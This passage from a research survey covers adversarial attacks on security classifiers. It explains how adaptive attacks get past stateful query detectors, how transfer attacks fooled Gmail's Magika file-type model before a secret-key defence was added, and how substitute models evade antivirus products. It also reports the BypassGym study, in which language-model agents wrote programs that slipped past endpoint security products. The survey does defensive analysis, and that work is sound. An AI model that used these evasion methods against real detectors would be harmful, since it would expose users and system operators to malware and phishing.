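The winners' attack used just over half as many queries as the third-placed contestant's, but the winners were the last to finish and the third-placed contestant was the first. If everyone had worked every day, the winners would have spent 84 person-days and the third-placed contestant 12. The extra 72 person-days would have saved 288 queries, or one query per quarter of a day. Few attackers would spend that much time to save a query unless each query put something valuable at risk.

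The true difference in effort is probably smaller, because these are calendar days and nobody recorded hours worked. The winners made their first submission on day 31 and described their approach as "wait-and-see". They had considered copying the detectors by sending many queries, but decided against it when they saw on the public leaderboard how few queries they had to beat. Their 320 queries therefore partly reflect the competition's rules. An attacker who paid little for queries and a lot for skilled labour might reasonably prefer the automated approach that came fourth.

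Research papers seldom count such effort. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and 27% did not mention costs. When they presented the work in 2023, they added that only three papers gave a cost in dollars and none included human effort. They suggest estimating effort from the time it takes to write an attack's code, for example by using its change history. That would help, but it would miss the time attackers spend learning how web pages and detectors work, and the first- and third-placed teams relied on that knowledge.

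## Detectors that keep a record of queries

So far, a query has carried an extra penalty for the attacker only when the classifier labelled it harmful. An operator who stores past queries can also react to queries that pass the classifier, because the queries in an attack resemble one another. Researchers call this a stateful defence.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) gives two reasons why an attack's queries resemble each other. A query attack improves its image in small steps, so each version is close to the one before. When the attacker sees only labels, the attack must also test many random points around the current image to choose its next step. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet photographs were, on average, 20 to 380 times closer together than two photographs picked at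 random.

### From fingerprint to rejection

Blacklight is the best-known stateful defence. Given a CIFAR-10 image, it groups the 3,072 colour values into bins 50 units wide, so that 120 and 128 count as the same value. It then lays the values out in a row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, which gives 3,053 overlapping runs. It combines each run with a secret number and converts the result into a hash, a short code that can't be reversed. The secret number prevents outsiders from predicting the hashes. The 50 numerically highest hashes become the image's fingerprint. If an attacker pushes one colour value into another bin, at most 20 of the 3,053 runs change, so on average fewer than one of the 50 hashes changes.

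Blacklight next compares the new image's hashes with the stored fingerprints of earlier queries. If the image shares more than 25 hashes with any one fingerprint, Blacklight treats it as part of an attack and rejects it, so the sender gets no label. The operator deletes the stored fingerprints about once a day to save space.

The similarity threshold is 25. A lower threshold catches attackers whose queries are less alike, but also more honest users whose images happen to be similar. In one test on CIFAR-10, lowering it to 15 raised the false positive rate from 0.0% to 0.74%.

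### Banning accounts or rejecting queries

A year earlier, Chen and colleagues had instead trained a neural network to produce similar encodings for an image and its slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copies. Their defence keeps a separate list of encodings for each account and measures the average distance between a new query's encoding and the 50 nearest ones on the list. If that distance is too small, the operator bans the account.

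Li, Shan and colleagues compared the two designs on CIFAR-10 with five attacks. The storage figures in the table follow from the two designs.

| | Chen and colleagues | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| Stored for each query | 256 numbers, or 512 bytes | 50 hashes, or up to 1,600 bytes |
| Scope of the store | One account | All accounts |
| Average queries before detection | 52–54 | 2–6 (28 for the Boundary Attack) |
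| False positives | 0.1%, set in advance | Under 0.1% |
| Time to check a query | Grows with the number of stored queries | Nearly constant |
| Share of attack queries detected | 1.0–1.8% | 69–99.6% |
| Success of an attacker who carries on after detection | 78–100% | 0% |

The last two rows assume that new accounts are free, which makes the older design look useless. That design clears an account's list after each detection and needs 50 stored queries before it can react again, so it can flag at most about 2% of an attack's queries and relies on banning the account. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries to produce one adversarial example and triggered 288 detections, so the attacker would have needed nearly 300 accounts. They also tried to get around their defence by disguising each query, for example by changing its brightness. The best disguise, which used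 a specially trained network, succeeded 76% of the time and still triggered 97 detections.

How hard it is to get 97 accounts depends on what the service requires of new users. Blacklight shares one store among all accounts, so switching accounts does not help the attacker. An attacker could instead stop at each rejection and resume after the next daily reset. Li, Shan and colleagues estimate that the fastest attack would then take about three years.

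Another test simulated far more efficient attacks by keeping only a few evenly spaced queries from each recorded attack. With 50 queries kept per attack, Blacklight detected between 89% and 100% of attacks, depending on the type. With ten kept, it detected every attack of one type but only 31% of another.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

All these results depend on attackers who don't know how to respond to a rejection. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested attacks that use rejections to learn how different two queries must be to avoid rejection, and then keep later queries at least that far apart.

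They tested four defences: the 2019 design, Blacklight, an image defence called PIHA that uses a different fingerprint, and a defence for a malware classifier in industrial devices. The table shows the range of success rates across six attacks on three of these defences. The last column gives the average number of queries in successful runs of the best adapted attack. If several attacks tied, it gives the average for the one that needed the fewest queries.

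| Defence | Inputs | Success, ordinary attacks | Success, adapted attacks | Queries, best adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 81–99% | 1,540 |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | 0% | 38–100% | 10,551 |
| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | 0–29% | 67–99% | 191 |
| PIHA | ImageNet | 0–28% | 46–100% | 1,892 |
| Malware defence | Program bytes | 0–91% | 30–100% | 615 |

An attacker could evade the 2019 design without adapting the attack to it. Newer attacks use so few queries that an attacker could spread them over 2 to 21 accounts and succeed at least 98% of the time. Part of the drop from 288 accounts comes from an easier goal, since Chen and colleagues required a particular wrong label, while in several newer attacks any wrong label counts as success. The easier goal is the relevant one for a security classifier with two labels.

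Blacklight made attacks more expensive. One attack on CIFAR-10 needed about 900 queries against an undefended model and 1,540 against one protected by Blacklight. Feng and colleagues estimate that, at the prices of commercial image services, the extra cost ranges from less than $1 to about $18 per adversarial example. That estimate covers only query fees. Attacks adapted to Blacklight learn from rejected queries, and Blacklight doesn't limit how many rejections an attacker can collect. An operator could make this learning more expensive by suspending accounts after repeated rejections, but would also suspend some honest users.

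Obvious repairs didn't help much. Making Blacklight treat less similar images as matches raised its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Running Blacklight and PIHA together left success rates of 63% to 95%. Feng and colleagues also considered answering suspicious queries with random labels to deny the attacker information, but they point out that someone could then get a wrong label simply by submitting the same image twice. This would be a serious flaw in a malware scanner, because an attacker could get a known malicious file labeled "harmless" by chance.

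Detectors still catch ordinary attacks more reliably than attacks adapted to evade them. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that Blacklight detected existing attacks in 95% to 100% of cases, but a randomised version of a new attack evaded it. A high detection rate against attacks that were not designed to evade a defence is therefore weak evidence that the defence works.

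### The trade-off with honest users

An operator could stop widely spaced queries by flagging almost any resemblance between inputs, but this would also flag some legitimate inputs, which resemble one another too. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) studies how far a defence can detect attacks while avoiding such false alarms.

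They begin with a toy model. The fingerprint rounds each of an input's $d$ values to the nearest whole number, and the defence reacts only if two fingerprints are identical. The attacker starts from an image and adds random noise with standard deviation $\beta$ to every value. If the original values are whole numbers, the altered image keeps the same fingerprint only if no value moves by more than half a unit. The chance of this is

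$$\left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\beta}\right) - 1\right)^d,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 values and $\beta = 0.15$, the defence catches 92% of the altered images. At $\beta = 0.2$ it catches only 29%. The defender could round more coarsely to catch them again, but more pairs of honest images would then share a fingerprint.

The general version covers any fingerprint that roughly preserves distances. Let $K_L$ and $K_U$ be the smallest and largest factors by which the fingerprint stretches the distance between two inputs, and let $M$ be the average distance between honest inputs. If the false positive rate is $\alpha_{fp}$, the detection rate for an input altered by noise $\delta$ satisfies

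$$\alpha_{det} \le \Pr\!\left(\|\delta\| \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha_{fp}}\right).$$

This bound is too loose to help an operator choose a threshold. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1%, a large improvement for users, changes the right-hand limit on $\|\delta\|$ by less than 1%. The more useful part is $M$, because the ceiling on detection falls when honest inputs lie close together, whichever threshold the operator picks.

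The experiments are better evidence of the trade-off. Hooda and colleagues measured false positives for Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million images from each of two datasets. Catching more attack queries always meant falsely matching more benign images, and the trade-off worsened as the attacker added more noise. More noise also hurts the attacker, because widely spaced queries give a poorer estimate of the gradient. A stateful defence may therefore slow an attack it fails to detect.

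At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a service that receives a million legitimate queries a day would reject 1,000 of them. The rate may rise as the service stores more queries, since each new image then has more chances to match one by accident. This may be one reason Feng and colleagues measured a rate of 0.2% for Blacklight on about a million images, while its designers had reported less than 0.1% on much smaller test sets.

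### Judging a whole sequence

The adapted attacks keep each pair of queries just different enough to evade detection, but they still send hundreds of queries about the same image. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that looks for this larger pattern by linking each new query to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough. Benign queries mostly stay unlinked or form small, loose groups. An attack produces a growing tree, because it sends a cluster of test images around one point, then moves to a new point and sends another cluster there.

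The defence adds up the similarities along all the links in a group and picks out groups with unusually high totals. A small neural network then checks whether each of these groups has the shape of an attack. Many moderately similar queries can therefore reveal an attack even if no two are similar enough to trigger Blacklight.

Across four image collections, the adapted attacks from 2023 succeeded 4% of the time on average against this defence, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. This defence needed about 20 queries to detect ordinary attacks, while the older defences each needed five. Its worst result was against one attack on CIFAR-10, which succeeded 20% of the time, probably because that attack sometimes finishes within ten queries.

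Li, Zhang and colleagues also hid queries from several attacks among legitimate ones, with attack queries making up only 1% of the traffic. The defence still found 94% to 97% of the attack queries, with false positive rates below 0.1%. These are good results, but the network had trained on examples of the same attack algorithms. The adapted attacks were also designed against defences that compare queries one pair at a time. An attacker who knew about the trees might try to break them up, for example by working on many unrelated inputs at once, and the 4% figure does not cover this.

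In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) also use the scores that the model gives to successive queries. Stills from a security camera may look almost identical, but the model's scores for them go up and down without any pattern. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the scores are correlated over time. The defence first groups similar queries, using a looser standard of similarity than Blacklight, and then runs a statistical test for this correlation on any group of at least 15. The operator can always run this test, even if users see only labels.

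The researchers tested the defence on sequences of 50 queries, 100 for each kind of sender. On ImageNet, it flagged all 100 attacks and none of the 100 sequences of camera stills. Blacklight with its standard settings also flagged every attack, but it flagged 96 of the camera sequences too. When tuned to avoid false alarms, it flagged no camera sequences but only 41 attacks.

In a second test, the researchers hid attacks in a mixed stream of photographs and camera stills. The new defence's false positive rate averaged 0.06 on ImageNet, compared with 0.42 for standard Blacklight, and detection took up to 45 queries on average. The comparison is more informative than the rates themselves, because the paper defines the false positive rate both as the share of benign queries that were flagged and as the share of flagged queries that were benign. The mixture was also deliberately hard, with camera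 stills making up more than a quarter of the benign images.

Lee and colleagues consider an attacker who spreads queries over several accounts, so that each account's queries contain only part of the attack. They didn't run a separate experiment with several accounts. A query store shared by all accounts should still contain the whole attack, but a defence that examined each account separately might never collect 15 related queries.

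Their evidence on adapted attacks is weaker. They ran two adapted attacks on 20 images from each collection, against the first stage only, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. However, the same two attacks also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%. The new versions were evidently much less effective than the originals, so their failure is weak evidence that the new defence would withstand a capable attacker.

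### Malware, phishing and honest near-duplicates

Almost all of this evidence comes from photographs. The main exception is the malware classifier that Feng and colleagues attacked, but its input is also much like a picture, with a program's bytes laid out in a square grid. The attacks changed values in the grid within a norm limit, and one baseline rotated the grid by up to ten degrees. Rotating a program's bytes would almost certainly break it, but an attack counted as a success whether or not the altered program could run. The experiment shows that the adapted attacks work on this classifier's inputs, but their success rate for working malware is unknown.

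In a small test on text, which is closer to spam, Blacklight reduced the success rate of a word-substitution attack on film reviews from 100% to 0%. An adapted version of the attack brought the rate back to 78% by changing an average of 20% of the words. That many changes could spoil a film review, but a spammer who only needs the offer to remain readable might accept them.

False positives are probably the larger problem. Successive versions of a program share most of their code, copies of a newsletter may differ only in the recipient's name, and thousands of legitimate shops build their pages from the same template. In terms of the theory, $M$ is small. None of these studies measured false positives on such files, messages or pages. The closest evidence is a test by Li, Zhang and colleagues on the frames of 100 videos of faces, in which Blacklight wrongly flagged 32% of the frames, PIHA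 24%, and the sequence-based defence 0.23%. The first two rates would be unacceptable for a mail filter. The third is encouraging, but video frames vary with lighting and camera angle, while software updates and newsletters vary in other ways. The correlation test might also wrongly flag a developer who repeatedly edits a program to stop a scanner from blocking it by mistake, because those edits depend on the scanner's earlier answers, as an attacker's do.

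Attackers in these domains also don't have to keep their changes small, so their queries may not resemble one another much. A useful fingerprint would have to capture the part the attacker can't change, and nobody has shown how to compute one for most kinds of file. An attacker who only needs some harmful input to get through could simply submit different inputs until one is misclassified. Chen and colleagues note that this could be done against their image classifier, which was 92% accurate and would therefore mislabel about one in 13 ordinary images.

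Finally, short attacks leave little to detect. Montaruli and colleagues' attack on phishing detectors needed at most 30 queries per page. The 2019 design cannot react before the 51st query, and the two sequence-based defences typically needed 20 to 45 queries on images. Blacklight reacted within a handful of queries on most image attacks, but it also raises the most false alarms on near-duplicates. An attack prepared entirely on a private copy of the model sends no exploratory queries for a detector to record.

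## Attacks prepared on local copies and substitute models

A query budget limits an attacker only when the queries go to the defender. An attacker who has the target model, or a good imitation of it, can search for an adversarial example in private and submit only the finished file, risking just one flagged query per file.

Attackers can sometimes prepare an attack on a local copy of the target model. Some developers publish their model's weights, which gives anyone white-box access. Others, such as antivirus vendors, distribute products that run on the customer's computer. An attacker who installs such a product usually cannot compute gradients but can query the model as often as the hardware allows, although a product that consults its vendor's servers may report what it scans. If the model runs only on the defender's servers, an attacker can try a transfer attack, which involves training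 a substitute model on similar data, preparing an adversarial example against the substitute, and submitting it in the hope that the target makes the same mistake.

An adversarial example transfers when it exploits a weakness that both models share. One that exploits a peculiarity of the substitute will probably fail. Attackers therefore often train $N$ substitutes, with parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$, and look for one permitted change $\delta$ that raises the average loss across all of them:

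$$\max_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(\theta_i, x + \delta, y).$$

Averaging across models tends to cancel out the peculiarities of each one and leave the weaknesses they share. Each extra model adds computing time, but the attacker still sends the target only one query.

### Magika's role in Gmail

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on Gmail's attachment scanner in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*. The researchers all worked at Google or Google DeepMind at the time, and the Gmail team gave permission in advance.

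Running every malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail first checks a file for signatures of known malware. If it finds none, it identifies the file's type and sends the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDF documents. One tool it uses to identify file types is Magika, a small neural network developed at Google. The version in the study reads 1,536 bytes of each file (512 each from the start, middle and end) and gives a probability for each of 113 file types. *Magika* (2024), which introduced the model, estimates that each day the model sends Microsoft Office scanners several million files that older methods would have missed.

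Magika identifies a file's type, not whether it is harmful, and Gmail uses that type to choose a scanner. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, Gmail may send the PDF to a scanner that was not built to detect PDF malware. The attacker then only has to fool Magika, which is much simpler than the PDF scanner.

Google had published Magika's weights, and the paper *Magika* warned that attackers might use them to find small changes to a file that cause a wrong answer. Nasr and colleagues sent several files through Gmail and found that Gmail behaved like the published model. White-box access is usually a generous assumption, but here an attacker could get it by downloading the model.

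### Five bytes and thirteen bytes

The researchers used 1,130 test files, ten of each type. At first, they did not require altered files to still open. Changing five bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of the files, and more than half needed fewer than three changes.

They then added the problem-space constraints that a real attacker faces: the altered file had to remain valid in its own format, the recipient's operating system had to recognise it, and any malicious function had to survive. They tested seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP, Word and Excel files. The attack now needed to change 13 bytes to reach a 90% success rate, and it reached 100% with no limit on the number of changes.

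The increase from 5 to 13 reflects the choice of file types as well as the constraints, because the first test covered 113 file types and the second only seven. Office files needed the most changes, so a different selection of formats would have given a different number. The more important result for a defender is that the constraints did not stop the attack.

The 90% figure also describes only Magika's errors. The researchers did not measure the share of malicious attachments that Gmail delivered. The paper's abstract could suggest that this share was 90%, because it moves directly from the figure to sending malware over Gmail.

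### One malicious file through Gmail

To test the whole system, Nasr and colleagues had to deal with Gmail's other checks. Gmail blocks a file named "sample.exe" before Magika processes it. A file whose name ends in ".pdf" seemed to go to the PDF scanner regardless of how Magika classified it. Fooling Magika therefore made a difference only for files without an extension that revealed their type.

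The researchers started with a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, because signature matching might have stopped a better-known file. They removed its extension and altered it to evade both Magika and traditional file-type tools. Gmail delivered an email with the file attached to a second account they controlled, and the file opened normally in the PDF viewer on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux. On other systems, the missing extension might prevent the file from opening, and the attacker would then have to persuade the recipient to restore it.

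This experiment is good evidence that an error in one component could defeat the whole system, but it involved one file and several favourable conditions, so it is weak evidence about how often that would happen. A criminal sending well-known malware to ordinary Windows users would have had a harder task.

### Replacing the published model

Gmail could respond by using a private model that differs from the published one. Nasr and colleagues tested several ways of making the private model different, against an attacker who knows everything about its design and training except its random choices and secrets. This attacker can also collect similar training data, and the researchers gathered 20 million files to train the attacker's substitute models.

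The simplest change is to train the same network again from a different random starting point. An attack prepared on one substitute then succeeded 35% of the time with ten changed bytes, compared with at least 90% for a white-box attacker, who has the weights. Adding a second substitute raised the success rate considerably, and adding more brought it close to the white-box rate.

| How the private model differs | Result for the attacker |
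|---|---|
| New training run | 35% success with 10 bytes and one substitute; close to the white-box rate with many |
| Different architecture | Lower success with one substitute; better with several varied ones |
| Reads different parts of the file | Much lower success at first; above 90% with enough substitutes |
| Adversarial training | Resists changes up to the size used in training; nearly always fails beyond it |
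| Gradients trained to differ from the published model's | Lower success with the published model alone; better with more substitutes |
| Scrambles the input with a secret key | 20% success with 50 bytes and 512 substitutes |

Most of these measures fail because the number of plausible architectures, or ways to select 1,536 bytes from a file, is limited, so an attacker can train substitutes that cover many of them. In the test of different file parts, the researchers trained up to 4,096 variants. They also found that an attacker could reduce the number of substitutes needed by sending probe files to the target to narrow down which bytes it reads.

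Adversarial training made the model less accurate on ordinary files. Training on 10-byte changes lowered its accuracy from 99% to 97%, and training on 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%. A mail provider that handles billions of files could hardly accept such a loss, especially since an attacker could respond by changing a few more bytes.

### The defence that Gmail deployed

In the measure that worked best, the system divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and scrambles each block with a secret key before the private model reads the file. The scrambling uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally has at least ten. The model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes.

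An attacker can train substitutes on bytes scrambled with other keys, but the same change to a file produces different scrambled bytes under each key. A change that fools the substitutes is therefore much less likely to fool the target. There are also far too many possible keys to train a substitute for each.

More rounds would better hide the relationship between the original and scrambled bytes but would also destroy patterns the model needs. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of rounds increased. One round kept the model useful and added less than a microsecond per file.

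Against this defence, an attacker with 512 substitutes, each with its own key, succeeded 20% of the time by changing 50 bytes. *Magika* reports that one training run took about a week, so 512 runs would take nearly ten years one after another on the same hardware. The attacker may need less time, because a substitute does not have to be as accurate as the original.

The 20% is a share of files, so an attacker with many different malicious files might still expect about one in five to reach the wrong scanner. Nasr and colleagues suspect that some of these successes were ordinary classification errors caused by large changes rather than real transfer, though either kind of error would help an attacker.

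The defence protects against attacks that transfer from the published model or similar substitutes, but not against someone who obtains the private model and its key. An attacker who can query the private model directly does better than one who relies on transfer, but needs many queries and so again faces the account limits and monitoring that offline preparation was meant to avoid. Google deployed the defence in Gmail, and Nasr and colleagues write that none of their attacks still work against the Gmail system.

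### What the number of changed bytes leaves out

Nasr and colleagues describe attacks by the number of bytes changed, but warn that this measure is imperfect because altered malware does not have to resemble the original. Malware authors already produce versions of the same program that share little code, and changing 1,000 bytes in a hidden comment on a web page is no more visible than changing ten.

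An attacker therefore has little reason to stop at 13 bytes, or at 50. Nasr and colleagues found that most common binary formats can have more than 1,000 freely changeable bytes among their first 2,048, and that their own defence can fail when an attacker changes many bytes, even at random. The 20% result at 50 bytes is thus a poor estimate of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

Small counts of changed bytes also make attacks look more impressive than they are. Five bytes in a three-megabyte file is one byte in 600,000, but Magika reads only 1,536 bytes, so the attacker has changed about one in 300 of the bytes that can affect the result.

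The number of changes is still useful for comparing defences under the same rules. If an attacker must make more changes to reach the same success rate against one model than against another, the first model is probably harder to fool. An operator who wants to know how hard an attack is would learn more from the number of substitutes the attacker must train, the time it takes to build a tool for each file format, and the number of other checks the file must pass.

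### Detectors of AI-generated images

Social media platforms resize and compress uploaded pictures, which could also defeat a transfer attack on an image detector by erasing the small changes that fool the detector. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, tested whether attacks on detectors of AI-generated images survive this processing.

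The researchers attacked four detectors with 1,500 images, half of them real and half generated, and allowed each colour value to change by at most 8/255. For most attacks, they used the other three detectors as substitutes for the one under attack. They simulated typical platform processing by shrinking each image to 75% and applying strong JPEG compression. A harsher version also blurred the image, added noise, and used more shrinking and compression. They did not upload images to real platforms, partly because the platforms' terms forbid such tests.

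The table gives the average AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random generated image higher than a random real one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, guessing gives 50%, and a value near zero means that the detector almost always scores real images higher than generated ones.

| Attack | No processing | Typical processing | Heavy processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 80.1% | 66.6% |
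| One substitute | 48.8% | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| Three substitutes | 0.1% | 16.4% | 50.0% |
| Three substitutes, with random resizing and similar changes during the search | 0.0% | 1.5% | 28.2% |
| Up to 500 queries to the target, no substitute | 73.8% | 65.7% | 57.1% |

Attacks prepared on three substitutes worked far better than attacks prepared on one, which often failed when the substitute's architecture differed from the target's. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark of transfer attacks on such detectors, cites earlier research that found the same difficulty. Applying random transformations during the search made the attack much more resistant to image processing, presumably because the search discarded changes that work only if every pixel stays the same.

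The transfer attacks that used several substitute models also did much better than the attack that queried the target directly with a budget of 500 queries. Query limits therefore do little to protect a detector if similar detectors are publicly available.

These figures overstate the threat in one respect. Mavali and colleagues altered the generated images to look real and the real images to look generated. Someone passing off a generated picture as a photograph has no reason to alter real photographs, and altering only the generated images would lower the AUROC less. The exact values are also uncertain, because the same paper's breakdown by image collection shows weaker results for several attacks. In that breakdown, the AUROC under the strongest attack averages about 9% after typical processing and 44% after heavy processing, both still worse than guessing.

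The researchers also attacked HIVE, a commercial detector whose design is secret, using all four research detectors as substitutes. On 200 images without any social media processing, a change of 8/255 reduced HIVE's AUROC from 98.9% to 76.6%. Much of this fall came from real photographs that HIVE now labelled as generated. On the more difficult half of the images, HIVE still caught 82% of the altered generated images at its recommended threshold. A smaller change of 4/255 worked better for the attacker and reduced this to 72%. A person trying to evade HIVE would thus have succeeded with roughly a fifth to a quarter of these images, which is much less than against the research detectors but still useful to someone with many images to post.

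Mavali and colleagues also replaced one detector's feature extractor with a version that other researchers had hardened by adversarial training. Under the strongest attack, without processing, the detector's AUROC rose from 0.1% to 72.2%, while its AUROC on unaltered images fell from 91.4% to 84.4%. They say they reused their earlier attacks, which relied on ordinary detectors as substitutes. An attacker who guessed that the target was hardened might do better with hardened substitutes.

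### What a defender gains from secrecy

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) studied this choice in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They ran nine transfer attacks on a collection of 181 image classifiers, some ordinary and some hardened against adversarial examples. The table shows the average share of images that the target model misclassified. The last column shows results for a hardened substitute of moderate strength.

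| Images and target | No attack | Ordinary substitute | Hardened substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary target | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10, hardened target | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary target | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, hardened target | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

On average, attackers did better when the substitute and target were both hardened or both ordinary. Most published tests had used only ordinary substitutes, which made hardened models look safer than they were. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from an ordinary substitute raised a hardened target's error rate by 4.6 percentage points, and the best from a hardened substitute raised it by 17.2. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025), which tested 23 transfer attacks against 11 defences, also reports serious problems in how earlier research evaluated transfer.

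If attackers benefit from matching their substitute model to the target, a defender might benefit from hiding whether the target is hardened. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to calculate the size of that benefit. For one attack on ImageNet, the target's error rates were as follows.

| | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary substitute | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Hardened substitute | 34.84% | 36.41% |

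A defender who must announce the choice should use the hardened model. The attacker then picks a hardened substitute, and the error rate is 36.41%. A defender who can keep the choice secret may do slightly better by using the ordinary model with some probability $q$. The best value makes the attacker's two options equally good:

$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q).$$

This gives $q \approx 0.215$ and an error rate of 36.07%. Secrecy therefore lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points, or about one image in 300.

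Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for all nine attacks on both datasets. Disclosure left the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 cases, but only by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could choose the best of the nine attacks, the loss was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. In these tests, hardening the model mattered far more than keeping the hardening secret. The small size of the losses is a more useful finding than their number, because in the game as set up, a defender who keeps the choice secret can always do at least as well as one who announces it.

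Publishing a model's weights discloses much more. In the Gmail study, keeping the weights secret clearly helped, but only until the attacker trained more substitutes. The secret key helped much more, even though the attacker knew how the defence worked. Cryptographers rely on the same principle when they publish an encryption method and keep only the key secret.

Nasr and colleagues argue that publishing Magika also helped defenders, because it let security researchers study and improve a real system. This is plausible in general, but their own study is weak evidence for it, because Google's researchers could presumably have examined the model without publishing it.

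Google has continued to publish Magika while using a different, defended version in Gmail. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) describes a new release that recognises more than 200 file types and reports over a million downloads of the software a month. Using separate versions seems reasonable if the defence works as reported, since the public gets a useful tool and an attacker learns little about the version that protects Gmail.

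### Antivirus products on the attacker's own computer

Antivirus companies seldom publish their detection rules or model weights, but anyone can run many of their products privately. In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what an attacker could learn this way from 11 Windows products, ten of them commercial. The researchers saw only yes-or-no verdicts on files and had no query limit.

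They assembled 241,070 malicious and harmless files and used about 67 queries per malicious file, or roughly 8 million queries per product. This is far more than any of the budgets for attacks on online services. At the speed they report, one product could process all of them in less than three days.

They then trained a substitute for each product. On files held out of training, the substitutes matched the products' verdicts 97.43% of the time. Malware altered using these substitutes evaded the products 83.78% of the time on average.

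Not all of these files would still have worked as malware. The researchers tested a separate set of 48 altered samples and found that about 92% still worked. If the same share applies to the main test, about 77% of the altered files would both evade the product and work. The researchers also focused on malware with relatively simple detection patterns, which made up about 93% of their samples, so the method may do worse on the rest.

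Antivirus companies update their products constantly, but over seven months this made the substitutes only slightly less effective. Average agreement between the substitutes and the seven products that the researchers could follow fell from 97.53% to 95.94%, and the average evasion rate of malware altered at the start of that period fell by about seven percentage points.

The study covers static scanning, in which a product examines a file without running it. Many products also watch what programs do and check suspicious files on the vendor's servers, and these layers might catch malware that the static scan misses. The tested products also combine machine learning with hand-written rules and signatures, so the results do not show how well the machine learning models alone would resist attack.

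### AI agents and endpoint products

Endpoint products monitor a computer while programs run and can stop a program that behaves suspiciously. *BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could get harmful programs past six of them. The researchers tested each product once with every combination of five lightweight language models and three kinds of malicious payload, for a total of 90 runs on their own isolated machines. A run succeeded if the payload worked and the product neither blocked nor stopped the program while the researchers were observing it.

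The agents wrote new programs instead of making small changes to existing ones, so the programs were not adversarial examples in the narrow sense. The test is still relevant to query budgets because each agent could try its program on a machine without the product, then test it against the real product up to ten times, with detailed feedback after each failure. The researchers also gave the agents a collection of public information about evasion.

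The agents succeeded in 71 of the 90 runs (78.9%). Successes ranged from 5 to 15 out of 15 runs per product, and from 10 to 17 out of 18 runs per model. Before the experiment, the researchers had tried the payloads in their standard form, without an agent, and these passed in only 3 of 18 combinations of payload and product.

In 58 of the 71 successful runs, the first program that the agent tested against the product got through, so the success rate would still have been 64% if the defender had allowed each agent only one attempt. For the two models with the most successes, a pass-or-fail answer after each attempt did not raise their overall success rate, while detailed feedback raised it from 14 of 18 runs to 15 for one model and 17 for the other.

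The supplied information mattered more. Without it, the same two models' successes fell from 17 and 15 to 13 and 9, though both still succeeded in at least half of their runs. The five models were cheap and lightweight, so the strongest current models could probably do better.

Yuan, Dong and colleagues ran the 71 successful programs again one to four weeks later, after the products had had time to update, and 62 still passed. This suggests that an attacker could prepare a program in private and use it weeks later, at least if the vendor had not seen it in the meantime.

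The researchers counted only whether a product blocked or stopped a program. They ignored alerts because the six products do not report them consistently, and because an attacker may not care about an alert if the program keeps running. In a company with a security team, however, an alert can lead someone to disconnect the computer within minutes. Some of the 71 programs that got past automatic blocking may have set off alerts, so the share that went unnoticed may be lower than 78.9%.

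## What attackers are seen to do, and what practitioners report

Researchers carried out almost all of the attacks described so far, and criminals may work quite differently. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore looked for signs of adversarial examples in real incidents. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, which held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In 2023, they reported finding no evidence in the database of a real incident caused by adversarial examples.

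An attack appears in such a database only if someone notices and reports it. The same researchers later found 100 phishing pages with signs of evasion in one company's records for a single month. Searching the database for "evasion" returns two results, so it evidently misses most evasion of every kind, and the lack of reports about gradients is only weak evidence that attackers don't use them.

### A month of uncertain cases

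The 100 pages came from a security company's working phishing detector. It combines several image classifiers, which identify logos, compare a page's appearance with that of genuine sites and look for login forms. The system gives each page a confidence score and automatically blocks or allows it, unless the score is inconclusive. Human analysts then examine the page, and their answers help improve the system. A phisher cannot query this detector directly, and can learn its verdict only by subscribing to the company's product, opening the page and waiting to see whether the company eventually blocks it.

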